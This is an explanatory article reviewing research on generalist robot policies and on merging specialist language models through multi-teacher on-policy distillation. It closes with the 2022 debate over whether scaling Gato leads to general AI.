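To add a task, Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of RoboCat on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations. The copy then practised the task on real robots, and the researchers added its recordings to the training data for the next version. A classifier trained on human labels labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers paired tasks that undo each other, such as putting a gear on a peg and taking it off, so that they didn't have to reset the scene by hand. Failed attempts were also useful, because any recording shows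 how to reach the arrangement in its own last image, and the software can treat that image as the goal.

To test whether practice helped, the researchers trained two networks of 364 million weights on human demonstrations of four new tasks, and trained one of them on practice recordings as well. That network did better on all four tasks. The researchers completed only one round of this process, so it is unclear whether a second would bring similar gains. People also still had to choose the tasks and demonstrate them first.

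The final RoboCat lifted gears with a real arm in 94 per cent of attempts and put them on pegs in 77 per cent. It built towers in only 23 per cent of attempts and inverted pyramids in 17 per cent.

On stacking and building tasks, RoboCat did better than a version trained on those tasks alone, which is evidence of transfer between related robot tasks. There was almost no benefit on an older stacking test with five sets of shapes, where RoboCat averaged 80 per cent success, compared with 78 for Gato and 79 for specialists trained only to stack. The models differed much more on some individual sets. On one, Gato succeeded 96 per cent of the time and RoboCat 68.

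### What the web adds and what other robots add

RT-2 started from vision-language models of up to 55 billion weights, trained on images and text from the web. Brohan and colleagues wrote each robot action as a string of numbers, so the model could produce it like any other text. They then continued training on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations.

On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, its predecessor with 35 million weights. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. It could also follow instructions unlike any in the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3. RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data, but it could apply the physical skills in the demonstrations to more objects, settings and instructions.

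O'Neill and colleagues studied what a robot can gain from other robots' recordings. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. Their experiments used data from nine of those kinds of robot. They compared models trained on the pooled data with the policy each laboratory had developed for its own data.

RT-1-X, the version of RT-1 trained on pooled data, beat the laboratory's own policy on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50 per cent higher. Pooling lowered performance where a robot already had plenty of data. On Google's robot, RT-1 succeeded 92 per cent of the time and RT-1-X only 73 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning the network was too small to learn such varied data well.

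RT-2-X, the version of RT-2 trained on the pooled data, reached 91 per cent on the same test. The researchers say it outperforms RT-1 where data is plentiful, but it beat RT-1 in only one of three tests, tied in another and was one percentage point behind on Google's robot. RT-2-X was also over a thousand times larger than RT-1 and had trained on web data, so this comparison does not show what pooling contributed.

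Further tests on Google's robot separate the effects of the ingredients better. In the table below, one column shows success at skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but never in the Google robot's own, and the other shows success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Weights | Robot data | Pretrained on web data | Skills from another robot | Unfamiliar objects and places |
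|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | Google's robot only | Yes | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion | Nine kinds of robot | Yes | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion | The same, without the dataset that contains the skills | Yes | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion | Nine kinds of robot | Yes | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion | Nine kinds of robot | No | 0% | 1% |

Training on data from other robots nearly tripled the model's success rate at skills from another robot's dataset, but made no difference to its performance with unfamiliar objects. Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed that dataset, so the model probably learned the skills from the other robot.

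Web pretraining mattered for both columns, but the last row makes it look more important than it is. A network with 5 billion weights is hard to train from scratch on this amount of robot data. RT-1, which is far smaller and had much lighter pretraining, did well on familiar tasks. The result therefore shows that large networks need web pretraining with this much robot data, not that all robot policies need it.

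### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, measured the benefit of pretraining much more carefully. A large behaviour model (LBM) is a network pretrained on demonstrations of many tasks. Toyota's version uses a diffusion head and learned from about 1,700 hours of data, including public recordings and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks.

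For each test task, the team trained a network from scratch on that task alone. They compared it with a copy of the pretrained model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On familiar tasks, they also tested the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

They ran 1,800 trials on real robots. Each combination of task, policy and test condition had 50 real trials and usually 200 in simulation. The person supervising the robot did not know which policy was in control. The policies took turns in random order from the same starting arrangement, which the supervisor recreated by matching the live camera image to a stored one. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the real trials and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of those.

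Fifty attempts are fewer than they sound. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such policies, it is about 10 points, so a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. Many robot studies make fewer attempts than this. The Toyota team counted a difference only if it passed a test at the 95 per cent level, corrected for the number of policies in the comparison.

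The table shows how many individual tasks had a clear winner by success rate.

| Tasks | Conditions | Fine-tuned model better | No clear difference | Single-task network better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, real robot | As in training | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar, simulated | As in training | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Familiar, simulated | Changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| New and complex, real robot | As in training | 2 | 3 | 0 |
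| New and complex, simulated | As in training | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New and complex, simulated | Changed | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned model was clearly better in all six settings. On familiar tasks, pretraining helped most when conditions changed. Both policies often failed on the new tasks, so there were few clear differences in success rate. When the team counted completed steps instead, the fine-tuned model was better on four of the five new real-world tasks.

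Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations got further than a single-task network trained on all of them. In simulation, the pretrained model needed less than 30 per cent of the data to match the single-task network.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model had no such advantage. In simulation, its average success on familiar tasks was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single-task networks, and on real robots under normal conditions it was lower. The team later found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered these scores.

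Toyota's best policies were specialists, each with its own fine-tuned weights. The study is strong evidence that pretraining on many tasks makes a specialist better and easier to train, but it gives little support to replacing a folder of specialists with one network.

The team also varied the amount of pretraining, using a quarter of Toyota's tasks, half, all, and all plus data from the Open X-Embodiment collection. With 15 per cent of the demonstrations for a new task, each increase clearly improved performance in simulation. More tasks also meant more hours of data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The statistics account for variation between individual attempts but not between training runs, since each result comes from a policy trained only once.

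### Human operators as the teachers

The Toyota team notes that most robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Robot policies therefore mostly imitate people, while most of Gato's control data came from trained agents.

As with recordings of people playing games, researchers don't have to define a reward or train a specialist first, but each additional hour of data takes an hour of someone's work. They also have no specialist's score to use as 100 per cent, so they usually report plain success rates.

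Data recorded from human operators reflects their limits. Bousmalis and colleagues found that people controlling their robot succeeded at the inverted pyramid task only 52 per cent of the time. People also pause more than trained agents do, and behaviour cloning copies the pauses. To work faster or more reliably than its operators, a robot needs another source of experience or a way to pick out the best parts of the recordings.

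### Copying specialists on real robots

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, has tried both. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion weights, trained on human demonstrations, web data, videos of people and the robots' own attempts, including failures. Some of those attempts were recorded from earlier models that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. Training on these recordings is close to Gato's plan of copying specialists, carried out on real robots.

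The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, received only a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive the next step in words, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and labels for the episode's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. In training, the labels describe what happened in each recording. When the robot is in use, the software sets them to quality 5, no mistakes and a length close to that of the fastest recordings of the task, much as a decision transformer is given a high target return.

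In the company's own tests, a single π0.7 model roughly matched the specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and it completed more boxes and laundry per hour than they did. Versions trained without the labels, or without the robots' own attempts, did worse on all these tasks. These results are good evidence that a shared network can retain the skills of several specialists on real robots. They are weaker evidence that copying the specialists let it surpass them, because the specialists were built on the older π0.6.

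Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. It did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It was also better than the earlier models at following an instruction to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what happens in all the training recordings of clearing a table.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of their data makes it difficult to measure how new the instructions for such tasks are. In one of their examples, the robot puts a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talks it through each step. The company can then train a second model to give those instructions, so that the robot can work alone. Combining familiar movements in a new order is useful, but in this case a person had to work out the order first.

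Physical Intelligence's product still includes fine-tuning. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots. This fits Toyota's finding that the shared network is most valuable as a starting point.

### Unfamiliar homes

The clearest recent results for unfamiliar homes come from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials across 30 homes. The same system without pretraining on the company's dataset of human behaviour completed it in 9 per cent.

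The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The evaluation was blind, and the company had collected no data in those homes beforehand. Both versions used the same hardware and task demonstrations, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the pretraining helped. No single test task made up more than 1.9 per cent of the pretraining data.

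These results also come from a company testing its own system. They cover new homes and objects, but the robot and the kinds of task were familiar. Figure reports that performance rose predictably with the amount of pretraining data, much as it does in language models. A success rate of 56 per cent is much better than 9 per cent, but a household robot that fails at nearly half its tasks would still need a lot of supervision.

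### Moving a skill to another body

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry tasks on those arms. It performed about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with them. These arms are longer and heavier than the ones that supplied most of the data, and they need a different way of folding.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that π0.7 had already trained on these arms for other tasks. The model combined a familiar skill with a familiar body, as RT-2-X did when it used another robot's skills on Google's robot. By contrast, the arm with the three-fingered hand was entirely new to RoboCat. Before fine-tuning, a version trained only on building tasks never lifted a gear with that arm. The final RoboCat succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 500 demonstrations and 86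 per cent after 1,000.

Sridhar, Gao and colleagues describe the record of transfer between robots as mixed, and note that transfer often does little better than training on the target robot's own data. They studied transfer in simulated kitchens, pretraining on three kinds of arm and testing on three other combinations of arm and gripper. They had only 50 human demonstrations per task for each test robot.

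They trained the network to predict the robot's actions and also things that look alike on every robot. The most useful of these was the path the gripper would trace across the camera image. Two arms can need quite different joint movements to lift a mug, but the gripper's path in the image is similar. Adding these predictions improved results by about 5 percentage points without data from other robots, and by 15 to 19 points with it, excluding the easy task of turning on a tap.

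On two of the test robots, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots then often did as well as 900 from the same robot. Both had a gripper that appeared in pretraining. On the third robot, whose gripper was new, data from other robots remained clearly worse than the robot's own.

### Where generalisation fails

High benchmark scores can disappear after small changes to the test. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from other groups, LingBot-VA and FastWAM. Both are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will look as well as what the robot should do. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and LIBERO-Plus, a variant that changes features such as the lighting, layout, camera and wording of instructions.

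| Test | LingBot-VA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, same conditions as in training | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 35.1% | 51.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, camera changes only | 9.5% | 16.4% |

More varied training data helps a great deal. The two models scored 84 and 88 per cent on the hard, randomised version of another benchmark, RoboTwin, when their training data included randomised scenes, but only 19 and 9 per cent when it included only clean ones. The models had mostly learned to cope with the kinds of variation in their data.

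Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause of failure on new tasks. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data to infer the robot's movement from two successive images. The model represents movement relative to the camera, which lets it work in scenes with different coordinate systems. They then gave it images of tasks absent from its training data and had a simulated robot carry out the inferred actions.

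The robot succeeded in 57.0 per cent of LIBERO trials with images from real recordings of the benchmark tasks. Replaying the recorded actions succeeded in 72.3 per cent. With images generated by two video models, Cosmos and WAN2.2, the robot succeeded in at most 0.4 per cent of trials, and it solved fewer than 6 per cent of tasks even with 50 attempts at each.

The 57.0 per cent shows that turning pictures into movements generalises fairly well, but not that a robot could work out an unfamiliar task for itself, because the recorded images already contain the solution. The generated pictures are therefore the weak point. Many looked plausible but had flattened grippers, impossible finger positions or objects that were not in the scene.

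The researchers then trained the video models to avoid the errors that matter for movement. If o is the current image, o′ the recorded later image and ô the generated one, the added loss is the average of

‖f(o, ô) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô) − v‖²,

where f is the inverse model's prediction and v is the correct value, calculated from the recorded action. A wrong shade of wallpaper hardly changes f, so it costs little, while a misplaced gripper costs a lot. Success on the held-out LIBERO tasks rose to 47.0 per cent for WAN2.2 and 51.7 per cent for Cosmos.

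The failure is relevant to π0.7, which also uses generated pictures of the near future. Ai and colleagues found that these pictures helped π0.7 follow complicated instructions. π0.7 may tolerate flawed pictures better because it trained on both real and generated ones and also receives instructions in words, while the robot that Zhao and colleagues tested depended on the pictures for every movement.

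The video models may have learned partly to suit the inverse model used to evaluate them. But the same loss also helped LingBot-VA, which generates actions without the inverse model. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent, still less than half its score under familiar conditions.

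## Merging specialist language models into one

A mathematics specialist and a coding specialist read and write the same tokens, so developers of language models do not have to reconcile different bodies. In 2026 several of these developers used an approach similar to Gato's. They trained specialists separately, then taught one network to match them all.

The developer copies a general model once for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, following instructions or agent work (tasks that take many steps and use tools), and trains each copy into a specialist by reinforcement learning. In mathematics the reward can depend on whether the final answer is right, and in coding on whether the program passes its tests. Another copy, the student, then learns from all the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi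 K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with MOPD.

### How a specialist grades the student

The student writes an answer to a prompt from one of the domains. The specialist for that domain then computes, at every position in the student's answer, the probability it would have given to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. Each token in a 5,000-token answer therefore gets its own correction, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives the whole answer a single reward.

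Grading the student's own answers also keeps small errors from building up, because the specialist corrects the student in situations the student itself has reached, as in DAgger. If the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", the specialist gives "54" a low probability, so the student learns to avoid it. The specialist also gives probabilities for what should follow the mistake, perhaps a high one for "wait".

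*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the objective as a weighted sum:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ × D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ), with D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ) = Σ π_θ(v) × ln(π_θ(v) / πᵢ(v)).

Here π_θ is the student, πᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is the importance the developer gives it. The second sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Policy Distillation* used for Atari in 2015. It is called the reverse KL when the student's probabilities are in front, as here, and the forward KL when the teacher's are.

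Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the specialist 0.6 and 0.4. Then

- reverse KL: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226
- forward KL: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

The reverse KL mainly penalises the student for giving too much probability to tokens that the specialist rarely produces. If the specialist gave the second token a probability of only 0.001 and the student still gave it 0.1, the reverse KL would be 0.37 and the forward KL 0.10. Giving too little probability to tokens that the specialist would use mainly increases the forward KL. If the student never produced the second token in the original example, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 0.51.

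A student trained with the reverse KL therefore tends to learn the specialist's most likely continuations and drop its rarer ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that transferring a skill requires this. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reverse KL did at least as well as the forward KL in experiments with five image-and-text specialists. It also notes that recent work questions the usual account of how the two differ.

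In most of these systems, only one specialist grades each answer, although the formula does not make this obvious. If several graded the same answer, the student would have to compromise between them, and the coding specialist would partly shape answers to mathematics problems. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers and the reverse KL to a geometric one. If there were only two possible tokens, and one teacher gave the first a probability of 0.98 while another gave it 0.5, the ordinary average would be 0.74. The geometric average would be 0.875, after rescaling so that the two tokens' probabilities sum to 1.

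Computing D over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so many developers use only the token the student wrote. The feedback for that token v is ln(πᵢ(v) / π_θ(v)). In the two-token example this is −0.405 for the first token and +1.386 for the second. The student writes the first token nine times out of ten, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.405) + 0.1 × 1.386 = −0.226, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it varies widely between samples.

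### DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 and others

DeepSeek used the full vocabulary because it found that the estimate that takes less computation often made training unstable. The larger version of its model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active for each token. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its domain, then trained it with reinforcement learning. It also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties on answer length. It then used more than ten specialists as teachers for one student model. This completely replaced the stage in the previous version's training that applied reinforcement learning to several domains together.

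Storing every teacher's probabilities at every position was impractical because the vocabulary had more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead stored each teacher's last internal vectors and recomputed the probabilities from them when needed. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer had to be in a chip's memory at a time.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model of 314 billion weights with seven teachers. The teachers and the student all started from the same general fine-tuned model. Six teachers learned by reinforcement learning, and the seventh, for software engineering, learned from further examples. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and agent work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. So developers also use the method to combine a skill with a way of behaving.

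### Comparisons with other ways of combining skills

DeepSeek claims in its report that distillation avoids the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning and weight merging. Xiaomi, the phone maker that built MiMo-V2-Flash, ran a controlled test of this claim. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights and trained specialists from it in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then combined the three skills in several ways.

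Mixed reinforcement learning trains one model on prompts from all the domains at once. Sequential training goes through the domains one after another. Offline fine-tuning copies answers that the specialists have written, as Gato copied recordings. Weight merging involves no further training. It adds the specialists' changes to the original model,

θ = θ₀ + λ × Σ (θₖ − θ₀),

where θ₀ holds the original weights and θₖ those of the k-th specialist. If reinforcement learning moved one weight from 1.0 to 1.3 in the mathematics specialist and left it alone in the other two, then plain averaging (λ = 1/3) gives 1.1. Task arithmetic, which allows a larger λ, gives 1.3 with λ = 1.

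The last column of the table shows scores on a scale where the starting model is 0 and each specialist is 1 on its own domain. These scores are averages over the three domains and include two tests that the other columns leave out.

| Method | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
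| Specialist for that domain | 54.8% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| MOPD | 51.5% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.4% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 0.857 |
| Offline fine-tuning | 51.6% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.824 |
| Sequential training | 48.5% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 0.775 |
| Averaging the weights | 47.8% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 0.328 |

MOPD performed best, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. About 60 per cent of that lead comes from a difference of eight tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where each model tried each of the 500 tasks once. Sequential training had a clearer weakness in mathematics. The model learned instruction following first and kept nearly all of it, but it gained only 57 per cent of the mathematics specialist's improvement, and its mathematics got worse while it learned software engineering.

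Ma and colleagues also report that the student matched its teachers in instruction following after about 25,000 examples and in software engineering after about 30,000, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the specialists had to be trained first, on 150,000 to 175,000 examples each, so MOPD does not save computation overall. It does let separate teams train specialists in parallel, and if training fails in one domain, only that specialist's training has to be restarted.

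With MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, the merged student beat the specialists on five of seven tests. It scored 94.1 per cent against the specialist's 93.9 on AIME 2025, and 83.2 against 82.6 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. It was 0.8 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 behind on IFBench. A large shared network can evidently keep almost everything its specialists learned, which Gato did not do on Atari.

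An earlier paper, *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result for an agent that operates desktop software. The researchers started from a model that completed 11.3 per cent of tasks in five programs, including an image editor and a word processor. Reinforcement learning on all five programs at once raised this to 30.6 per cent. Five separate specialists, each tested on its own program, averaged 32.2 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on 3,500 of the specialists' successful runs and trained it further with reinforcement learning on all five programs. This model completed 34.5 per cent of tasks.

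That generalist learned from the specialists' practice as well as its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. A version trained on the five programs by supervised fine-tuning alone reached only 27.9 per cent. Copying the specialists' runs seems to have helped mainly by giving the generalist a better starting point for trial and error.

### Why the teachers need a common ancestor

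Reed and colleagues trained Gato from random weights, using recordings of specialists that had little in common. The specialists in MOPD begin as copies of the student, so they share its architecture, its vocabulary and everything it learned from trillions of tokens of text. The student has to learn only how each specialist has changed since it was copied.

Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. At the start of distillation, the average KL divergence between student and teacher was 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 with the original specialist. The trained student scored 51.6 per cent on AIME 2026, down from 65.3 with the original specialist. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1 per cent. Both variants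 had worked about equally well with the original specialists.

Specialists trained from the same base model can also have their weights merged, and in some cases merging alone provides most of the improvement. Chang and colleagues averaged the weight changes of their five specialists, with no further training, and the score rose from the base model's 58.1 to 67.6. The base model needed 200 updates of MOPD to reach that score. Starting from the merged model, 50 updates raised the score to 69.8, close to the 70.9 average from using the best specialist in each domain.

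Merging works less well when the specialists have changed a lot. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists trained with heavy fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The best form of weight merging recovered 42 per cent of their average gain over the student, and plain MOPD recovered only 30 per cent. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also warns that transfer can fail when the teacher and student were fine-tuned very differently.

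Liang and colleagues recovered 97 per cent of the specialists' gain with a more elaborate method. They started from the average of the student and all the specialists, and chose prompts that a specialist could solve and the student could not. They gave every teacher equal influence, used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to prevent drift, and finished with a short round of training on the weakest skills. However, the specialists' average gain was only 3.6 points, so the 12-percentage-point difference in recovery between plain MOPD and the best weight merge is less than half a point on the benchmarks.

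### When one teacher drowns out the others

A student can fail to learn from one of its specialists even when the right specialist is chosen for each prompt. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The merged student did not beat the best single-specialist student at any size. With 9 billion weights, the starting model averaged 57.1 on six tests, the best single-specialist student 58.5 and the merged student 58.4. The merged student learned almost nothing from the mathematics specialist, although a student taught by that specialist alone did learn from it.

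The cause was a form of interference. The instruction-following specialist's feedback varied far more from token to token than the mathematics specialist's. Instruction-following answers made up about 1 per cent of the tokens, but for the 4-billion-parameter model they supplied 94 per cent of the combined gradient at the start of training.

Li and colleagues multiplied each domain's feedback by

w = σ(all) / σ(domain), kept between 0.25 and 4,

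where σ is the standard deviation of the feedback in the current batch. If it were 0.2 overall, 0.6 for instruction following and 0.1 for mathematics, the multipliers would be 0.33 and 2. This raised the 9-billion model's score to 59.6, and the scores of the smaller models by more than 2 points. At the two smaller sizes, turning down instruction following alone brought most of the gain. The rescaled students scored higher than the best single-teacher students at every size, though in some cases the difference could be due to chance.

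More surprisingly, offline fine-tuning did better than any version of MOPD in Li and colleagues' study. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 when trained to copy a fixed set of the specialists' answers, about a point above the three specialists' average on their own domains. Task arithmetic scored 60.5. Ma and colleagues found the opposite order. Li and colleagues' methods differed in computation and in the length of the training answers, so their result does not show that copying fixed answers is better in general. But the case for having the student write its own answers is weaker than the number of companies doing so suggests. Chang and colleagues also cite work by Xie and others in which well-tuned offline distillation matched MOPD.

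### Tests outside the training tasks

All these scores come from the domains the specialists taught. A general agent also has to handle harder problems than it trained on and use several skills in one task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*.

They began with a small transformer of 100 million weights and artificial arithmetic word problems, where the number of operations sets the difficulty. The base model learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. They trained one copy of it by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then used that copy to teach a second copy on problems of the same length. On those problems, the student achieved 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement over the base model. It achieved less of that improvement, 76 to 86 per cent, on problems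 with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The researchers trained three mathematics specialists from it, each on a different set of problems. The merged students nearly matched the specialists on ordinary tests such as GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, but every method made the model worse on three sets of competition problems.

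| Training | Average loss on competition problems, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|
| Specialists, by reinforcement learning | 11.4 points |
| Students with one specialist as teacher | 8.6 points |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 15.7 points |
| MOPD with two or three specialists | 11.2 points |
| Students taught by the larger Qwen3-32B | 3.0 points |

Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar if all three specialists kept more than 97 per cent of the starting model's score. The competition problems count as unfamiliar because at least one specialist had become worse at them, so it is unsurprising that the specialists' students did too. The last row avoids this problem because Qwen3-32B was better than the starting model at competition problems. Its students still lost ground on them, while almost matching Qwen3-32B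 on the familiar tests.

Narrow training data was much of the cause. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with more varied ones and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat the starting model on all five tests. In another experiment, they added coding prompts with the original model as the teacher. This raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8 to 67.5 per cent, slightly above the original model's 65.8, and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2 points. Commercial developers use far broader data than GSM8K, so their models probably lose less. In a preliminary run with a model of 235 billion weights, the researchers saw no sign that size alone removes the problem.

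In the second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues taught the model two skills from separate data, then tested it on tasks that need both. This bears more directly on the question of general agents.

| Skills taught separately | Task that combines them | Before | After MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use | Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| Mathematics, long documents | DocMath | 55.4% | 60.6% |
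| Mathematics, long documents | GSM-Infinite | 50.9% | 49.8% |
| Coding, long documents | Code questions in LongBench-v2 | 44.0% | 44.0% |

The separate skills improved a good deal. In the second experiment, for example, the score on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents, rose from 40.5 to 56.2 per cent, and the score on GSM8K rose from 83.4 to 95.5. Scores on the combined tasks improved in two of four cases. On average, the students scored 24 per cent below the best teacher on combined tasks and 4 per cent below on the separate ones. Mixed reinforcement learning did no better overall, at 26 per cent below.

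These tests used stronger general models as teachers, not specialists trained from the same base, so the student's own limits may partly explain why it fell short of them. Comparing the student with its starting model is fairer, but some of the tests are small. Scores on the code questions are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests there were about 50 questions. With so few, a real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

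Mixed training can be better than distillation at combining skills when the combination is easy to learn. The researchers taught a three-layer transformer two arithmetic operations and held back problems that require applying one after the other. The distilled students levelled off at 80 to 90 per cent on the held-back problems, while mixed reinforcement learning, after a short supervised warm-up, eventually passed them.

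### What the merging adds

Much of the merged models' ability predates the specialists. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3 per cent on AIME 2025 before merging and 94.1 per cent after. Ma and colleagues' smaller model improved more, for example from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent on IFBench, but reinforcement learning produced that gain in the specialist, and merging transferred it to the combined model.

Some of the generality also appears during specialisation, because training a language model in one domain can improve it in another. Gato's Pong specialist could not have improved at stacking blocks by playing Pong. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared two specialists made from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on code alone raised the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 63.4 to 85.6 per cent, compared with 91.8 for the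 mathematics specialist. Training on mathematics alone raised the score on HumanEval+, a coding test, from 45.7 to 71.3. Practice in one domain may have taught the model to reason at length, or brought out abilities from pretraining that both domains use.

The same researchers combined the two Olmo specialists without any gradient steps. They chose each layer's weights to keep its outputs as close as possible to each specialist's on that specialist's own text. The merged model averaged 61.1 per cent over seven tests, compared with 59.8 and 53.6 for the specialists, but on most of the tests it was level with or slightly behind the better of the two.

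Keeping the specialists separate, with a program to choose between them, is therefore a serious alternative to merging, as it was for Gato. If the program always chose correctly, the separate specialists would score 1 on Ma and colleagues' scale, where the merged model scored 0.937. A merged model is easier to run, and it can handle a conversation that moves from mathematics to code. It should help most on tasks that need two specialists' skills at once, because the program can pick only one specialist. Wang and colleagues got mixed results on such tasks, and their specialists did not come from a common base model. Repeating the tests with specialists that do, and with training data as broad as commercial developers use, would show whether merging produces skills that none of the specialists had.

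## Is this a route to general agents?

Merging gives developers one language model with most of its specialists' skills, but it has had mixed results on tasks that need two of those skills at once. Researchers and commentators debated a similar question about Gato in May 2022. They agreed that one network could hold hundreds of skills, but disagreed about whether extending the same approach would lead to a general agent.

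### The dispute of May 2022

An opinion piece in The Next Web (13 May 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was unlikely to arrive in our lifetimes. Its author compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. In the author's view, a general system would learn to do new things without prior training on them.

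Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and a co-author of the Gato paper, replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the full thread, which appears in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, de Freitas listed the problems to solve as bigger, safer and more efficient models, but also smarter memory, more kinds of input, "innovative data" and learning both online and offline. De Freitas thought that solving these problems would deliver AGI and that philosophy about symbols would not, because large networks have no trouble creating and using symbols.

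That list makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because memory, data and online learning cover much of what the critics thought was missing. If scaling includes learning from one's own experience, de Freitas predicted later progress fairly well, but he is then no longer claiming that a larger Gato would be enough.

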